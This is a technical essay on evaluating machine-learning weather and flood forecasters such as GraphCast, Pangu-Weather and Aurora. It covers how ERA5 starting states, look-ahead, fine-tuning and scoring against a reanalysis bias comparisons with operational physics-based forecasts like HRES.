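The best-documented case outside weather forecasting is in flood forecasting. In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict river flow up to seven days ahead and compared it with GloFAS, the global flood forecasting system of the European Union's Copernicus programme. They wanted to compare the two at equal lead times, but the archive of forecasts from the current GloFAS version covered less than a year. So they used the GloFAS reanalysis, which has no lead times, and called its estimates "nowcasts".

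ERA5 is corrected with weather observations, but the GloFAS reanalysis runs a river model on ERA5's weather and does not correct the result with recent river measurements. Its advantage over a five-day forecast is that its weather input comes from a reanalysis, while the learned forecaster used ECMWF's weather forecasts for the days ahead. Neither had access to current readings from the river gauges that served as the reference.

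Nearing and colleagues scored flood predictions by return period. A two-year flood is one that a river reaches about once every two years. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted and observed flows crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. For each gauge, they combined precision (the share of predicted floods that occurred) and recall (the share of actual floods that the system predicted) into an F1 score. They calculated the thresholds separately for the observed flow and for each model, so a river model that always underestimates the flow by the same proportion is not penalized. This removes part of the local mismatch that distorts comparisons at weather stations.

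At a five-day lead time, the learned forecaster's F1 scores were slightly better than those of the GloFAS reanalysis for one-year floods. The differences for two-year and five-year floods were not statistically significant. At lead time zero, the learned forecaster was better at 70% of gauges for two-year floods and at 49% for ten-year floods.

GloFAS had another advantage in this test. Nearing and colleagues scored the learned forecaster only on gauges and periods left out of its training data. Recalibrating GloFAS in the same way would have taken too much computation, so its scores include some gauges and years that its developers had already used to calibrate it. But the learned forecaster used two additional rainfall data sets, one from rain gauges and one from satellites.

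A tie under these conditions is a strong result for the learned forecaster, because the mismatch in lead time puts it at a disadvantage. But the tie doesn't show how much better it is than a five-day GloFAS forecast, which would also have had to use forecast weather. Nor does it show that the learned system can predict rain five days further ahead. The system was already better at lead time zero, probably in part because it converts rainfall into river flow more accurately, and this initial advantage offsets the accuracy it loses over the next five days.

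*Njord* (2026), a comparable ocean study, uses an operational physics-based forecasting system, GLO12, as the baseline for a learned forecaster, and uses the ocean reanalysis GLORYS12 only as a reference. In a separate test against drifting buoys and floats, the learned forecaster was more accurate than GLO12 near the surface and less accurate at depths of 100 to 300 metres. Both are forecasting systems, so these differences are evidence about forecast skill that a comparison with GLORYS12 could not provide.

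### When the score of a reanalysis is useful

A reanalysis score still roughly indicates how closely a gridded product can match station observations. In the Norwegian study, the six-hour forecasts had errors about as large as ERA5's. At that lead time, predicting the large-scale weather better would improve the forecasts little unless they also represented local wind better.

The marker is also informative at longer lead times. At 72 hours, the forecasts' mean squared error was about 10, while ERA5's was 7.3, so roughly three quarters of the squared error would remain even if the forecasts matched the stations as well as ERA5 does. Error also varied far more between stations than between forecasters. HRES's RMSE was below 1.8 metres per second at Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, and 4.69 at Fakken, on an exposed coastal ridge, while the three forecasters' overall scores differed by only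 0.07.

ERA5's score can also help separate the effect of lead time from that of time of day. Forecasts in such studies often all start at midnight, so a 12-hour forecast is always for noon and a 24-hour forecast is always for midnight. If ERA5's error is also larger at noon, part of the rise and fall in the forecasts' errors probably comes from local conditions that the grid does not capture.

For these purposes, the reanalysis should be evaluated at the same stations and hours as the forecasts, with the same interpolation. A chart should show it as a separate line with no lead time, labelled with its grid spacing and whether it used the stations' readings. The baseline in the skill score should be a forecast with the same lead time, corrected for local bias if the learned forecaster was trained on station data.

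## Starting a forecast from a reanalysis

A learned forecaster started from ERA5 uses later observations than HRES, which starts from the operational analysis, even when both forecasts have the same lead time. This advantage is usually equivalent to three to six hours of lead time. The two starting states also come from different versions of ECMWF's system, and the resulting difference in quality can matter as much as the later observations.

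### The age of the newest observation

Suppose a learned forecast and an HRES forecast both start nominally at 00 UTC on Tuesday and describe 00 UTC on Wednesday, a lead time of 24 hours. If the learned forecast starts from ERA5, it draws on observations up to 09 UTC on Tuesday. HRES draws on observations up to 03 UTC, by the usual figure for the operational analysis. At the valid time, the age of the newest observation is

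age = lead time − look-ahead

This gives 24 − 9 = 15 hours for the learned forecast and 24 − 3 = 21 hours for HRES.

| Lead time | Age with an ERA5 start | Age with an operational start | Reduction in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 hours | 21 hours | 29% |
| 5 days | 111 hours | 117 hours | 5% |
| 10 days | 231 hours | 237 hours | 3% |

The gap is six hours at every lead time, but it matters less at longer ones. Six hours is more than a quarter of the age of HRES's newest observation at one day, and about a fortieth at ten days.

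Forecasts that start at 06 or 18 UTC have no head start, because the two look-aheads are equal. The operational analysis has had a longer look-ahead at midnight since June 2019. The newest observation used in a 24-hour HRES forecast from midnight is therefore about 19.6 hours old at the time being forecast, and the head start shrinks to about four and a half hours.

Nobody could have used this head start in real time. If the midnight analysis reaches users as quickly as the noon one, a learned forecast can start from it at about 05:40 UTC, more than three hours before ERA5's window closes. By the time the preliminary ERA5 state appears, the days covered by a five-day forecast started from it have already passed. Evaluations that start from ERA5 are therefore hindcasts, forecasts run afterwards for past dates, often from data that were unavailable on those dates.

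### GraphCast at different starting times

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *GraphCast*, their paper on Google DeepMind's learned forecaster of the same name. They compared forecasts started from ERA5 states at 00 and 12 UTC with forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC. Those from 00 and 12 UTC were measurably more accurate, from short lead times to long ones. Rasp and colleagues put the difference in RMSE at up to 5% in their paper on WeatherBench 2.

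This is because the ERA5 states for 00 and 06 UTC on the same day come from one window, so both contain observations up to 09 UTC. A forecast that starts at 06 UTC uses no newer observations than one that starts at 00 UTC, and only starts six hours further along the same trajectory.

If a learned forecaster imitated ERA5's physics model perfectly, its forecast from midnight would reproduce ERA5's 06 UTC state after six hours and from then on match its forecast started at 06 UTC. Both forecasts would have the same error for Thursday noon, but the one from midnight would have a lead time six hours longer. On a chart of error against lead time, its curve would therefore lie six hours to the right and look better at every lead time. A real forecaster adds some error of its own in those first six hours, which makes the shift smaller, so the longer look-ahead can shift the curve by roughly six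 hours at most at these starting times.

The test does not completely isolate the effect of look-ahead, because the time of day changes too. Lam and colleagues scored forecasts every 12 hours, so those started at 00 and 12 UTC were also valid at 00 and 12 UTC. HRES also had lower errors at those hours, even though its nominal look-ahead was three hours at all four starting times. The gap for HRES narrowed with lead time and seemed to be settling at less than 2%. Some of GraphCast's 5% may therefore not come from later observations. The test may also understate the value of the longer look-ahead in the starting state, because ERA5's states for 00 and 12 UTC contain later observations than those for 06 and 18 UTC, and Lam and colleagues thought that this could make the former harder to predict.

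To be fair to HRES, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast only at 06 and 18 UTC in their main comparison. ECMWF ran HRES for only 3.75 days from those hours, so the comparison switched to HRES forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC beyond 3.5 days. Lam and colleagues expected this switch to give HRES a slight advantage.

In this comparison, which used data from 2018, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. For geopotential at 500 hectopascals (hPa), a measure of the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, its RMSE was roughly 7–14% lower. GraphCast had no head start here, and one of up to 5% would have made that margin look considerably larger.

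WeatherBench 2 uses 00 and 12 UTC instead. Rasp and colleagues chose these hours because ECMWF's ensemble forecasts and its hindcasts from ERA5 were available only at those times, and because most earlier studies of learned forecasters had used them. They also note that ECMWF makes its 06 and 18 UTC analyses with fewer assimilation cycles, so switching to those hours would not have made the starting states fully equivalent. Learned forecasters that start from ERA5 therefore have a head start in the benchmark, which in its test year, 2020, was closer to four and a half hours than to six.

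### From percentages to hours

The introduction to *HealDA*, the January 2026 paper on making analyses with machine learning, gives a larger estimate. It cites the GraphCast study as showing that differences in look-ahead shift error curves by 12 hours or more. But *HealDA*'s own experiments found a smaller effect.

In one of them, the researchers ran FourCastNet 3 from ERA5 states at different times of day. Forecasts started at 00 or 12 UTC were about as accurate as forecasts started at 06 or 18 UTC with lead times three to six hours shorter.

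The other experiment changed the look-ahead but not the starting time. HealDA, the paper's learned system, estimates the state of the atmosphere from 24 hours of observations, normally from 21 hours before the analysis time to three hours after it. The researchers moved this window back by three hours, so that it ended at the analysis time, and ran FourCastNet 3 from both sets of analyses. Without those three hours of look-ahead, forecasts reached a given level of error about three hours earlier. Their continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for ensembles, rose by about 3% on average, and the loss was nearly uniform over the whole forecast.

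GraphCast's 5% can be converted into hours as well. If the error doubles every T hours, a forecast whose RMSE is lower by a fraction r is ahead by

hours gained = T × log₂(1 / (1 − r))

The HealDA paper lists scores for the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in 2022, which can be used to estimate a typical T. Between day 1 and day 5, the RMSE of 500 hPa geopotential rose from 47 to 280 m²/s², doubling about every 37 hours. The RMSE of temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 kilometres up, rose from 0.77 to 1.62 °C, doubling about every 90 hours. A 5% reduction in RMSE therefore corresponds to about 2.8 hours of lead time for geopotential and 6.6 hours for temperature. This conversion is rough because errors do not grow at a constant rate and the scores come from ECMWF's ensemble mean rather than from GraphCast.

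The conversion agrees with the three to six hours measured for FourCastNet 3, and both are close to the theoretical limit of six hours. Twelve hours is too high for forecasts that start from ERA5 at the usual times. A shift that large is conceivable only between more extreme cases, such as an ERA5 state from the beginning of a window, which has a 12-hour look-ahead, and an analysis with no look-ahead.

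A percentage reduction in RMSE can mislead on its own, because the same head start produces a larger reduction for a variable whose error grows quickly. A six-hour head start would lower the RMSE by about 11% for geopotential and by less than 5% for temperature.

### The quality of the starting state

A starting state can be better for reasons other than later observations. To first approximation, the HealDA paper describes the error of a forecast as

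error at time t ≈ error at the start × e^(growth rate × t)

How fast forecast error grows depends on the atmosphere and on the forecasting model. If the errors in two forecasts grow at the same rate, the forecast with the larger initial error stays behind by a roughly constant number of hours.

The HealDA researchers tested this with three forecasters trained on reanalysis data: FourCastNet 3, Microsoft's Aurora and FengWu. They ran each one from ERA5 and from HealDA's analyses without retraining it. HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5 from satellite, aircraft, balloon and surface observations. Unlike ECMWF's assimilation system, it doesn't use a short forecast as a background, and it uses data from fewer instruments. For each forecaster, the researchers averaged the results of 128 forecasts from 2022. All started at 06 or 18 UTC, so both starting states had a look-ahead of three hours.

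| Forecaster | Lead time lost by starting from HealDA instead of ERA5 |
|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | Up to 12–18 hours |
| Aurora | About 12 hours |
| FengWu | About 18–24 hours |

Look-ahead cannot explain any of this loss, because it was the same for both starts. The loss is also two to four times as large as the maximum benefit of ERA5's longer look-ahead at midnight. The error curves for the two starts were nearly parallel, as the formula predicts when only the initial error differs.

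Most of the loss came from errors in large-scale weather systems, about 1,000 kilometres across, and missing detail mattered much less. HealDA's analyses have a grid spacing of about 100 kilometres, and the researchers averaged ERA5 to the same grid before starting the forecasts. When they used ERA5 at its finer published spacing instead, the three forecasters gained less than about three hours. But Pangu-Weather became unstable during its first few six-hour steps when it started from the coarser fields, whether from ERA5 or HealDA, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

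The scoring favoured forecasts started from ERA5, because ERA5 was also the reference. This probably exaggerates the loss over the first two days, when a forecast still resembles its starting state. But the researchers also compared six-hour forecasts from FourCastNet 3 with instrument readings that neither analysis had used. The forecasts started from HealDA had slightly larger errors for every variable, so ERA5 was the better starting state by that measure too.

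Physics-based forecasts depend on their starting state in the same way. In *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial*, Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues (2019) ran one version of the IFS from ERA5 and from ERA-Interim, ECMWF's previous reanalysis. They started a five-member ensemble on the first day of every month from 2000 to 2016. When they scored each set of forecasts against the reanalysis it had started from, the ERA5 forecasts were better for most variables up to the third week outside the tropics and the fourth week within them. The ERA5 forecasts were still generally better when they scored both sets against ERA-Interim, which should have favoured the forecasts started from ERA-Interim.

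An advantage at the start can last for weeks, even though by then six extra hours of observations make the information only slightly more recent. ERA5 had a decade of improvements over ERA-Interim in its model and assimilation method, and a grid spacing of 31 kilometres instead of 79. The operational analysis now has similar advantages over ERA5. When a learned forecaster started from ERA5 is compared with HRES, those advantages reduce the head start it gets from the extra observations.

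### Learned forecasters with operational starts

Running a learned forecaster from an operational analysis is a direct way to find out how much it depends on ERA5. On the WeatherBench 2 website, Rasp and colleagues list nine learned or partly learned forecasting systems. Seven start from ERA5, and the other two are versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from the operational analysis used by HRES.

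Rasp and colleagues found that these operational versions scored very similarly to the versions started from ERA5. This is the main reply to the concern about the head start, because if the learned forecasters' success had come from ERA5's later observations, the operational versions should have scored much worse.

"Very similar" is still compatible with the effect Lam and colleagues measured. A change of a few percent is easy to overlook on a scorecard where models differ from HRES by 10% or more. The switch also replaces an older analysis system with a newer one, which can make up for the lost hours of observations. In that case, equal scores mean that the two effects roughly cancel, and the extra observations in the reanalysis may still give forecasts an advantage.

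The comparison also depends on the reference. If researchers score each version against the analysis it started from, ERA5 for one and the operational analysis for the other, both forecasts begin with zero error. The first score then hides any difference in the quality of the starting states, and similar curves mainly show that the errors grow at similar rates. WeatherBench 2 scores learned forecasters against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, so a reader needs to know which rule applies to an operational version before treating the tie as evidence about starting states.

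In an early test of Pangu-Weather, ECMWF researchers Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) started forecasts from both ERA5 and the operational analysis, and scored them all against the operational analysis (*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*). Their charts cover the Northern Hemisphere from March 2022 to February 2023. The forecasts started from the operational analysis were generally better up to about day 4, depending on the variable and region.

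This reverses the expected advantage, but the choice of reference again affected the result. At lead zero, a forecast from the operational analysis matches the reference exactly, while one from ERA5 already has an error. In the HealDA paper, the two states differed by about 25 m²/s² for 500 hPa geopotential in 2022, about half the ensemble mean's RMSE at one day. Some of the advantage of starting from the operational analysis over the first days therefore comes from the scoring. The rest may come from the newer analysis being better, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

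Pangu-Weather can forecast well without starting from ERA5. In a test at ECMWF, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started it and HRES from the same operational state and compared their forecasts over the winter of 2022–23. Beyond day 3, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as low as that of HRES for temperature at 850 hPa and geopotential at 500 hPa. Its developers had reported that it beat HRES on many variables, using ERA5 both as the starting state and as the reference. The ECMWF test changed the starting state, the reference and the test period, so it is not clear which change explains why Pangu-Weather matched HRES instead of beating it.

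### Fine-tuning on operational analyses

A forecast model trained only on ERA5 has not been trained on operational analyses. These differ systematically from ERA5 in places, for example in temperature near the ground, and contain finer detail. Developers can reduce this mismatch by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished model on a smaller set of more relevant data.

Microsoft, for example, trained Aurora 1.5 on ERA5 data from 1981 to 2023 and then fine-tuned it on operational analyses from 2018 to 2023 (Siegert, 2026, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*). GraphCast's operational version was fine-tuned in a similar way, but Pangu-Weather's was not. Pangu-Weather is the cleaner test of a change in starting state because GraphCast's two versions also differ in their training. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve on the results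 they got with Pangu-Weather.

ERA5 can become the less suitable starting state once a learned forecaster has been fine-tuned. Siegert notes that starting Aurora 1.5 from ERA5 may lower its skill slightly. Starting every learned forecaster from ERA5 to treat them equally can therefore put the fine-tuned ones at a disadvantage.

Fine-tuning may also leave traces of both data sets in a forecaster. In the international comparison *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found that most learned models became too cold at 500 hPa as the forecast went on. They suggest that the cause may be temperature differences between ERA5 and the analyses used for fine-tuning. The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), trained its learned model on a different data set, ICON-DREAM, without fine-tuning, and that model's temperature bias was stable.

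### Giving both forecasters the same start

Researchers can remove the head start by running both forecasters from the same state, for example by starting the physics-based forecast from ERA5 too. ECMWF has done this for research, running ten-day hindcasts from ERA5's 00 and 12 UTC states with the same IFS version that produced the reanalysis, on a grid similar to that of many learned forecasters. Rasp and colleagues call these hindcasts a "like-for-like baseline" for a learned forecaster that starts from ERA5 and is scored against it.

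Suppose a learned forecaster has an RMSE of 1.8 °C at three days, compared with 2.2 °C for the hindcast and 2.0 °C for HRES. The learned forecaster's error is 18% lower than the hindcast's. Since both had the same starting state, observations and reference, this difference comes from the forecasting models. Its error is 10% lower than that of HRES, but that difference also reflects the starting state and possibly the reference.

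The hindcast is a weak baseline, however, because it shares ERA5's older model and coarser grid. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues included it in their comparison for the winter of 2022–23, along with a low-resolution run of the newer IFS started from the operational analysis. The low-resolution run was more accurate than the hindcast and less accurate than HRES, and they attribute its advantage over the hindcast to the better starting state. Pangu-Weather, also started from the operational analysis, was more accurate than the hindcast beyond day 3 but only matched HRES. Beating the hindcast is good evidence that a learned model has improved on the physics of 2016, but it doesn't show whether users should choose that model over today's operational forecast.

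ECMWF uses the hindcasts for a different purpose, to estimate how much of the improvement in HRES comes from upgrades to the system. Some years have weather that is easier to predict, which lowers the errors of every forecast. Because the model behind the hindcasts never changes, a rise or fall in their accuracy mostly reflects that year's weather. If HRES improves more than the hindcasts do, the extra improvement probably comes from the upgrades.

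The other option is to start every model from an operational analysis. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the World Meteorological Organization supports, does this on a large scale. By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts to its archive, from physics-based, learned and hybrid models. The hybrids are physics-based models that follow a learned forecast for the large-scale pattern. The core protocol is 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, started three days apart. The organisers chose 2024 partly because many learned models are trained on data up to 2022 and fine-tuned on later years.

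Participants can submit two versions of these forecasts, one started from their own centre's analysis, as in daily operation, and the other from ECMWF's operational analysis. Comparing models that start from ECMWF's analysis shows how well they forecast from the same information. Comparing the two versions of a single model shows how much its starting state matters. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe sensitivity to the starting state as largely unstudied for learned and hybrid models.

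In the first results, for temperature at 500 hPa, every physics-based model improved when it started from ECMWF's analysis. The other centres' models had all been less accurate than ECMWF's when they used their own starting states. With ECMWF's analysis, the RMSE of DWD's physics-based model became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model, so at least for DWD the gap came from the starting state. The researchers scored the forecasts against analyses from five centres, weighted equally, which limits the advantage a model can gain by resembling any one of them.

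The learned models from the Canadian weather service and the US agency NOAA also made better forecasts when started from ECMWF's analysis, mainly between days 3 and 7. They may be making good use of a better starting state, or they may work best with data similar to their training data, since both centres trained their models on ERA5 and fine-tuned them on ECMWF analyses. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call the second explanation a possible "memory" of the training data. They propose testing it with DWD's learned model, whose training did not involve ERA5. If that model does not improve with ECMWF's analysis, they plan further fine-tuning experiments with the Canadian and US models.

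A common start can also disadvantage a physics-based model that normally starts from different data. The model from NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory had almost no temperature bias when it started from its own analysis, but it developed a long-lasting warm bias when it started from ECMWF's. Starting all models from the same analysis is thus a fair test of how they respond to that analysis. It doesn't fully show how well each model would perform with an analysis suited to it, so the project collects both versions.

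### Live trials

In a live trial, participants submit each forecast before the weather it describes, so none can start from an ERA5 state that does not exist yet. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a live competition that began in 2025, asks teams to forecast weekly conditions about three and four weeks ahead. At three weeks, a six-hour head start would reduce the age of the newest observation by only about 1%, so removing that head start changes little. The live format helps more by preventing teams from adjusting their forecasters to the test period or reporting only favourable dates.

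The head start matters more for forecasts of the next few days. Live forecasts can already be compared at this range, because ECMWF issues its learned AIFS forecast alongside its physics-based one every day. An archive of both, saved as they were issued, contains only forecasts that users could have received at the time.

Testing under live conditions also shows a real timing advantage of learned forecasters. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, while HRES takes about an hour. If both forecasts are due at the same time, a centre could wait almost an hour longer for observations before starting GraphCast. A test that starts both models from the same state leaves out this advantage, and a test that starts the learned model from ERA5 replaces it with a larger one that no centre could offer its users.

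### Current use of ERA5 starts

Researchers still start forecasts from ERA5 in late 2026, and in some studies this does no harm. In a paper dated 6 November 2026, Siegert tested whether learned forecasters lose accuracy when they run with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which is faster and uses less energy. He ran five forecasters from 52 ERA5 states in 2024, divided equally among 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, and scored them against ERA5. Half of these forecasts had a nine-hour look-ahead. But each 16-bit forecast started from the same state as its 32-bit counterpart, so the extra observations helped both equally. RMSE changed by at most 1.4%, a difference that unequal starts could easily have hidden.

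The same scores would be less suitable for a comparison with HRES, because the head start at 00 and 12 UTC would no longer cancel out. They also don't rank the five forecasters on perfectly equal terms, because Aurora was fine-tuned on operational analyses. Siegert could not include AIFS, the learned forecaster that ECMWF runs every day, because the test starts from ERA5, which does not archive six ocean-wave variables that the current version of AIFS needs as input.

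## Scoring forecasts against a reanalysis

A score against ERA5 measures a forecast's distance from ERA5, which can be larger or smaller than its distance from the actual weather. The difference depends on how much the forecast's errors resemble ERA5's. A forecasting model trained on ERA5 usually shares more of those errors than HRES does.

### Measuring error with an imperfect reference

Let e be the error of the forecast (forecast minus truth) and r the error of the reference (reference minus truth). When a researcher subtracts the reference from the forecast, the truth cancels and e − r remains. If both errors average zero, squaring this difference and averaging over many cases gives

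measured mean square error = var(e) + var(r) − 2 cov(e, r)

The researcher wants to know var(e), the forecast's true mean square error. The reference's own error adds var(r), which is the same for every forecaster scored against that reference. It therefore does not change their ranking, but it makes the percentage differences between them look smaller. The covariance, cov(e, r), is the average product of the two errors. When the forecast and the reference tend to be too warm or too cold at the same times, the covariance is positive and lowers the measured error. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, derive the same equation for whole states of the atmosphere.

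In an invented example, two forecasters predict temperature with the same true RMSE of 1.0 °C, and the reference has an error of 0.5 °C. The correlation between the forecast's errors and the reference's errors is 0.4 for the learned forecaster and 0.1 for the physics-based one. The covariance is this correlation multiplied by the sizes of the two errors, so the measured RMSEs are

learned: √(1.00 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.4 × 1.0 × 0.5) = √0.85 = 0.92 °C

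physics-based: √(1.00 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.0 × 0.5) = √1.15 = 1.07 °C

Scored against the reanalysis, the learned forecaster appears to have a 14% lower error than its rival, although the two are equally accurate. Its measured error is too low, and its rival's is too high. A forecast's measured error is too low when the correlation between its errors and the reanalysis's errors is above a threshold, and too high when the correlation is below it. The threshold is half the ratio of the reanalysis's error to the forecast's, which is 0.25 here.

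Suppose that at a longer lead time both have a true RMSE of 3.0 °C, and the correlations have fallen to 0.1 and 0.05. The measured RMSEs are then 2.99 and 3.02 °C, and the false advantage is under 1%. The larger forecast error alone would have reduced the false advantage to about 5%, and the weaker correlations alone would have reduced it to about 2%.

The effect can also reverse a ranking. If the physics-based forecaster in the first case had a true RMSE of 0.9 °C, its true error would be 10% lower than the learned forecaster's, but its measured RMSE would be higher, at 0.98 °C against 0.92 °C. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* describes a similar problem for probability forecasts. When the observations are faulty, the score can favour the forecaster who predicts the truth less well, and it can hide real changes in performance if the quality of the observations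 varies over time.

Nobody can measure ERA5's error directly, but the difference between two analyses gives a rough estimate of it. According to slides from NOAA, Simmons and Hollingsworth used this approach in 2002 with analyses from ECMWF and the UK Met Office. The HealDA paper reports that ERA5 and the operational analysis differed by about 25 m²/s² for 500 hPa geopotential in 2022. If their errors were independent and equally large, each would be about 18 m²/s². That is more than a third of the ensemble mean's RMSE at one day, 47 m²/s², but only about 6% of its RMSE at five days. The real error is probably larger, because the two analyses use many of the same observations and related models, and their difference doesn't include any error they share.

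### Systematic errors

If the errors do not average zero, the equation gains another term:

measured mean square error = var(e) + var(r) − 2 cov(e, r) + (mean of e − mean of r)²

Scoring therefore misses any bias that a forecast shares with the reference, and it counts the reference's bias as error in an unbiased forecast. Suppose ERA5 is always 0.5 °C too warm in some region, and a learned forecaster has copied this bias while a physics-based forecaster has no bias there. Both have random errors of 1.0 °C. Their true RMSEs are 1.12 °C for the learned forecaster and 1.00 °C for the physics-based one. If we score them against ERA5 and ignore its random error, the RMSEs are 1.00 °C for the learned forecaster and 1.12 °C for the physics-based one.

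This applies separately to each place, season and time of day. A reference that is too warm over one continent and too cold over another may have no bias on global average, but the two regional biases do not cancel in the RMSE because the errors are squared before they are averaged.

Rasp and colleagues found that learned forecasters tended to have smaller average biases than physics-based ones in WeatherBench 2, especially at short lead times. They scored the learned forecasters against ERA5, so the small biases show average agreement with ERA5, which is a weaker result than agreement with the weather. They also caution that one year is a short period for estimating a bias. For example, all the models were too cold over Siberia in 2020 because none fully predicted a persistent heat wave there.

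### Why forecasts share ERA5's errors

Training is the most direct cause. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and ERA5, over forecasts of up to three days. The best prediction by that measure is ERA5's average value given the starting state, which equals the expected true value plus ERA5's expected error. Training therefore rewards a model for reproducing ERA5's predictable errors, such as those that recur over the same mountains every winter night. The model cannot learn errors that depend on chance errors in future observations.

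The IFS was not trained to predict ERA5, so Ramavajjala and Mitra argue that scoring it on ERA5 is not necessarily meaningful. They compare this to robotics, where a machine trained in a simulator must still be tested in the real world. In their view, ERA5 is a very good simulation of the weather, and a learned forecaster also needs to be tested against the real weather.

HRES outperformed GraphCast mainly in the stratosphere. In training GraphCast, Lam and colleagues gave the levels at and above 50 hPa, roughly 20 kilometres up, only 0.66% of the total weight. This suggests that GraphCast's advantage was smaller where training put less weight on matching ERA5, though the stratosphere may also have been harder to predict for other reasons.

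Physics-based forecasts share some of ERA5's errors too, because HRES comes from a later version of the model that produced ERA5. If both versions form too little cloud in the same region, HRES and ERA5 will both be wrong there. That is why the physics-based forecaster in the first example has a correlation of 0.1 instead of zero. *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors in the ECMWF Data Assimilation* (2021) notes that the model's systematic errors affect any score against an analysis to some extent. In its experiments with different treatments of model error, scores rose or fell sharply during the first 24 to 48 hours, as the forecasts moved away from the starting analysis and returned to the model's own climate. The RMSE of 500 hPa geopotential is less sensitive to such errors than many other measures, and the experiments had similar scores on it after those first two days.

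The remaining cause is the starting state. A forecast started from Monday's ERA5 state inherits that state's error. ERA5's estimate for Tuesday also builds on a short forecast from an earlier ERA5 state, and observations only partly correct that forecast, so some of Monday's error remains in both the forecast being scored and the Tuesday estimate.

In the earlier thermometer example, the background had an error variance of 1.0. The analysis had an error variance of 0.2 and kept 20% of the background's error, so the covariance between the two errors is also 0.2. If a researcher scores the background against this analysis, the measured mean square error is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the RMSE is 0.89 °C instead of the true 1.0 °C.

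A much worse thermometer would increase the distortion. If its error variance were 4.0, its weight would be only 0.2, and the analysis would keep 80% of the background's error. The measured RMSE would be 0.45 °C, less than half the true value. With no thermometer, the analysis would equal the background and the measured error would be zero. A forecast can therefore seem most accurate in the places where the analysis is least accurate. According to the NOAA slides, one of the "bad symptoms" of treating an analysis as the truth is that researchers underestimate errors in regions with no data, or wherever the assimilation gives observations little weight.

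### Earlier research on scoring against analyses

Meteorologists knew about this problem long before machine-learning forecast models existed, because forecasting centres commonly score their forecasts against their own later analyses. Neill Bowler of the Met Office wrote about it in 2008, and in a 2015 paper he and his colleagues called the practice dangerous, particularly at short lead times, because each analysis depends on earlier forecasts from the same system. The practice remains common because an analysis has a value at every point of the model's grid.

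Researchers tested the effect with the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaotic behaviour. They generated a true sequence from it, added errors to create artificial observations, and ran 200,000 cycles of forecasting and assimilation with an ensemble of 400 members. Because they knew the true sequence, they could check each scoring method against the forecast's actual error. Scoring against the analysis always gave the smallest RMSE, and the forecast's errors correlated with the analysis's errors at every setting they tried.

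Such scores can also mislead developers who use them to choose settings. Bowler and colleagues varied the background error assumed in the assimilation. The true forecast error was smallest when this value was about 0.036, but the error measured against the analysis was smallest at about 0.026, so a developer who relied on the measured error would have made the forecasts worse. A lower assumed background error gives the observations less weight, which keeps the analysis closer to the forecast and makes the forecast seem better.

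*Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment* (Privé and Errico, 2015) uses a more realistic simulation to estimate how long the effect lasts. Privé and Errico treated a 13-month run of an ECMWF model as the real atmosphere. They created artificial observations from it at the times and places of real ones from 2011, and added realistic errors. They fed these into NASA's assimilation system, which uses a different model, and ran a 14-day forecast every day. They then scored the July and August forecasts twice, against the simulated atmosphere and against the NASA system's own analyses.

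Scoring against the analyses made forecast errors look significantly too small for up to 48 hours. For humidity about 1.5 kilometres up, the measured error variance at 24 hours was 25–50% of the true value, so the RMSE was 29–50% too low. The measured temperature error at about 500 hPa was also too small at 24 hours, but by 48 hours it was close to the true error for large weather systems. Errors in upper-level winds looked too small for almost three days, and errors in the broadest humidity patterns still looked too small after five days.

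The measured error was sometimes too large instead, because NASA's analyses contained more fine-scale temperature variation than the simulated atmosphere did. At those scales the extra variation outweighed the covariance, so forecasts scored worse for not matching detail that the simulated atmosphere did not contain.

Privé and Errico also found that the measured error grew too fast between the first and second day, because it started too low and then caught up. A chart of error against lead time can therefore mislead readers about how quickly a forecaster loses skill, even if the chart is accurate at later lead times. These figures describe a physics-based system scored against its own analyses, so they do not measure the false advantage of a learned forecaster on ERA5. But Ramavajjala and Mitra point out that a forecast that starts from ERA5 and is later compared with ERA5 has the same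 kind of dependence. Training on ERA5 adds to it.

Correcting the score afterwards is difficult. If the errors of the forecast and the reference are independent, a researcher can subtract var(r) from the measured mean square error to recover the true one. Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, states that the method assumes this independence when the reference is observations. With ERA5 as the reference, the same subtraction can make the comparison less accurate. In the first example, it lowers the RMSE from 0.92 to 0.77 °C for the learned forecaster and from 1.07 to 0.95 °C for the physics-based one. Both values are now too low, and the learned forecaster's false advantage has grown from 14% to 18%.

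Bowler and colleagues proposed adding noise instead. Many centres run an ensemble of analyses, whose spread is meant to match the typical error of their average. Scoring against one randomly chosen member adds that spread to the measured error. In the thermometer example, this raises the mean square error from 0.8 to 1.0, the correct value. The result is exact only if the assimilation weights everything optimally, the spread is correct, the ensemble is large and the forecast is the one that served as the background. It does not hold in general for forecasts several days ahead. Adding noise also does not remove a difference between two forecasters, because it increases both errors by the same amount. In the first example, independent noise with a variance of 0.25 would still leave the learned forecaster with a false advantage of 11%.

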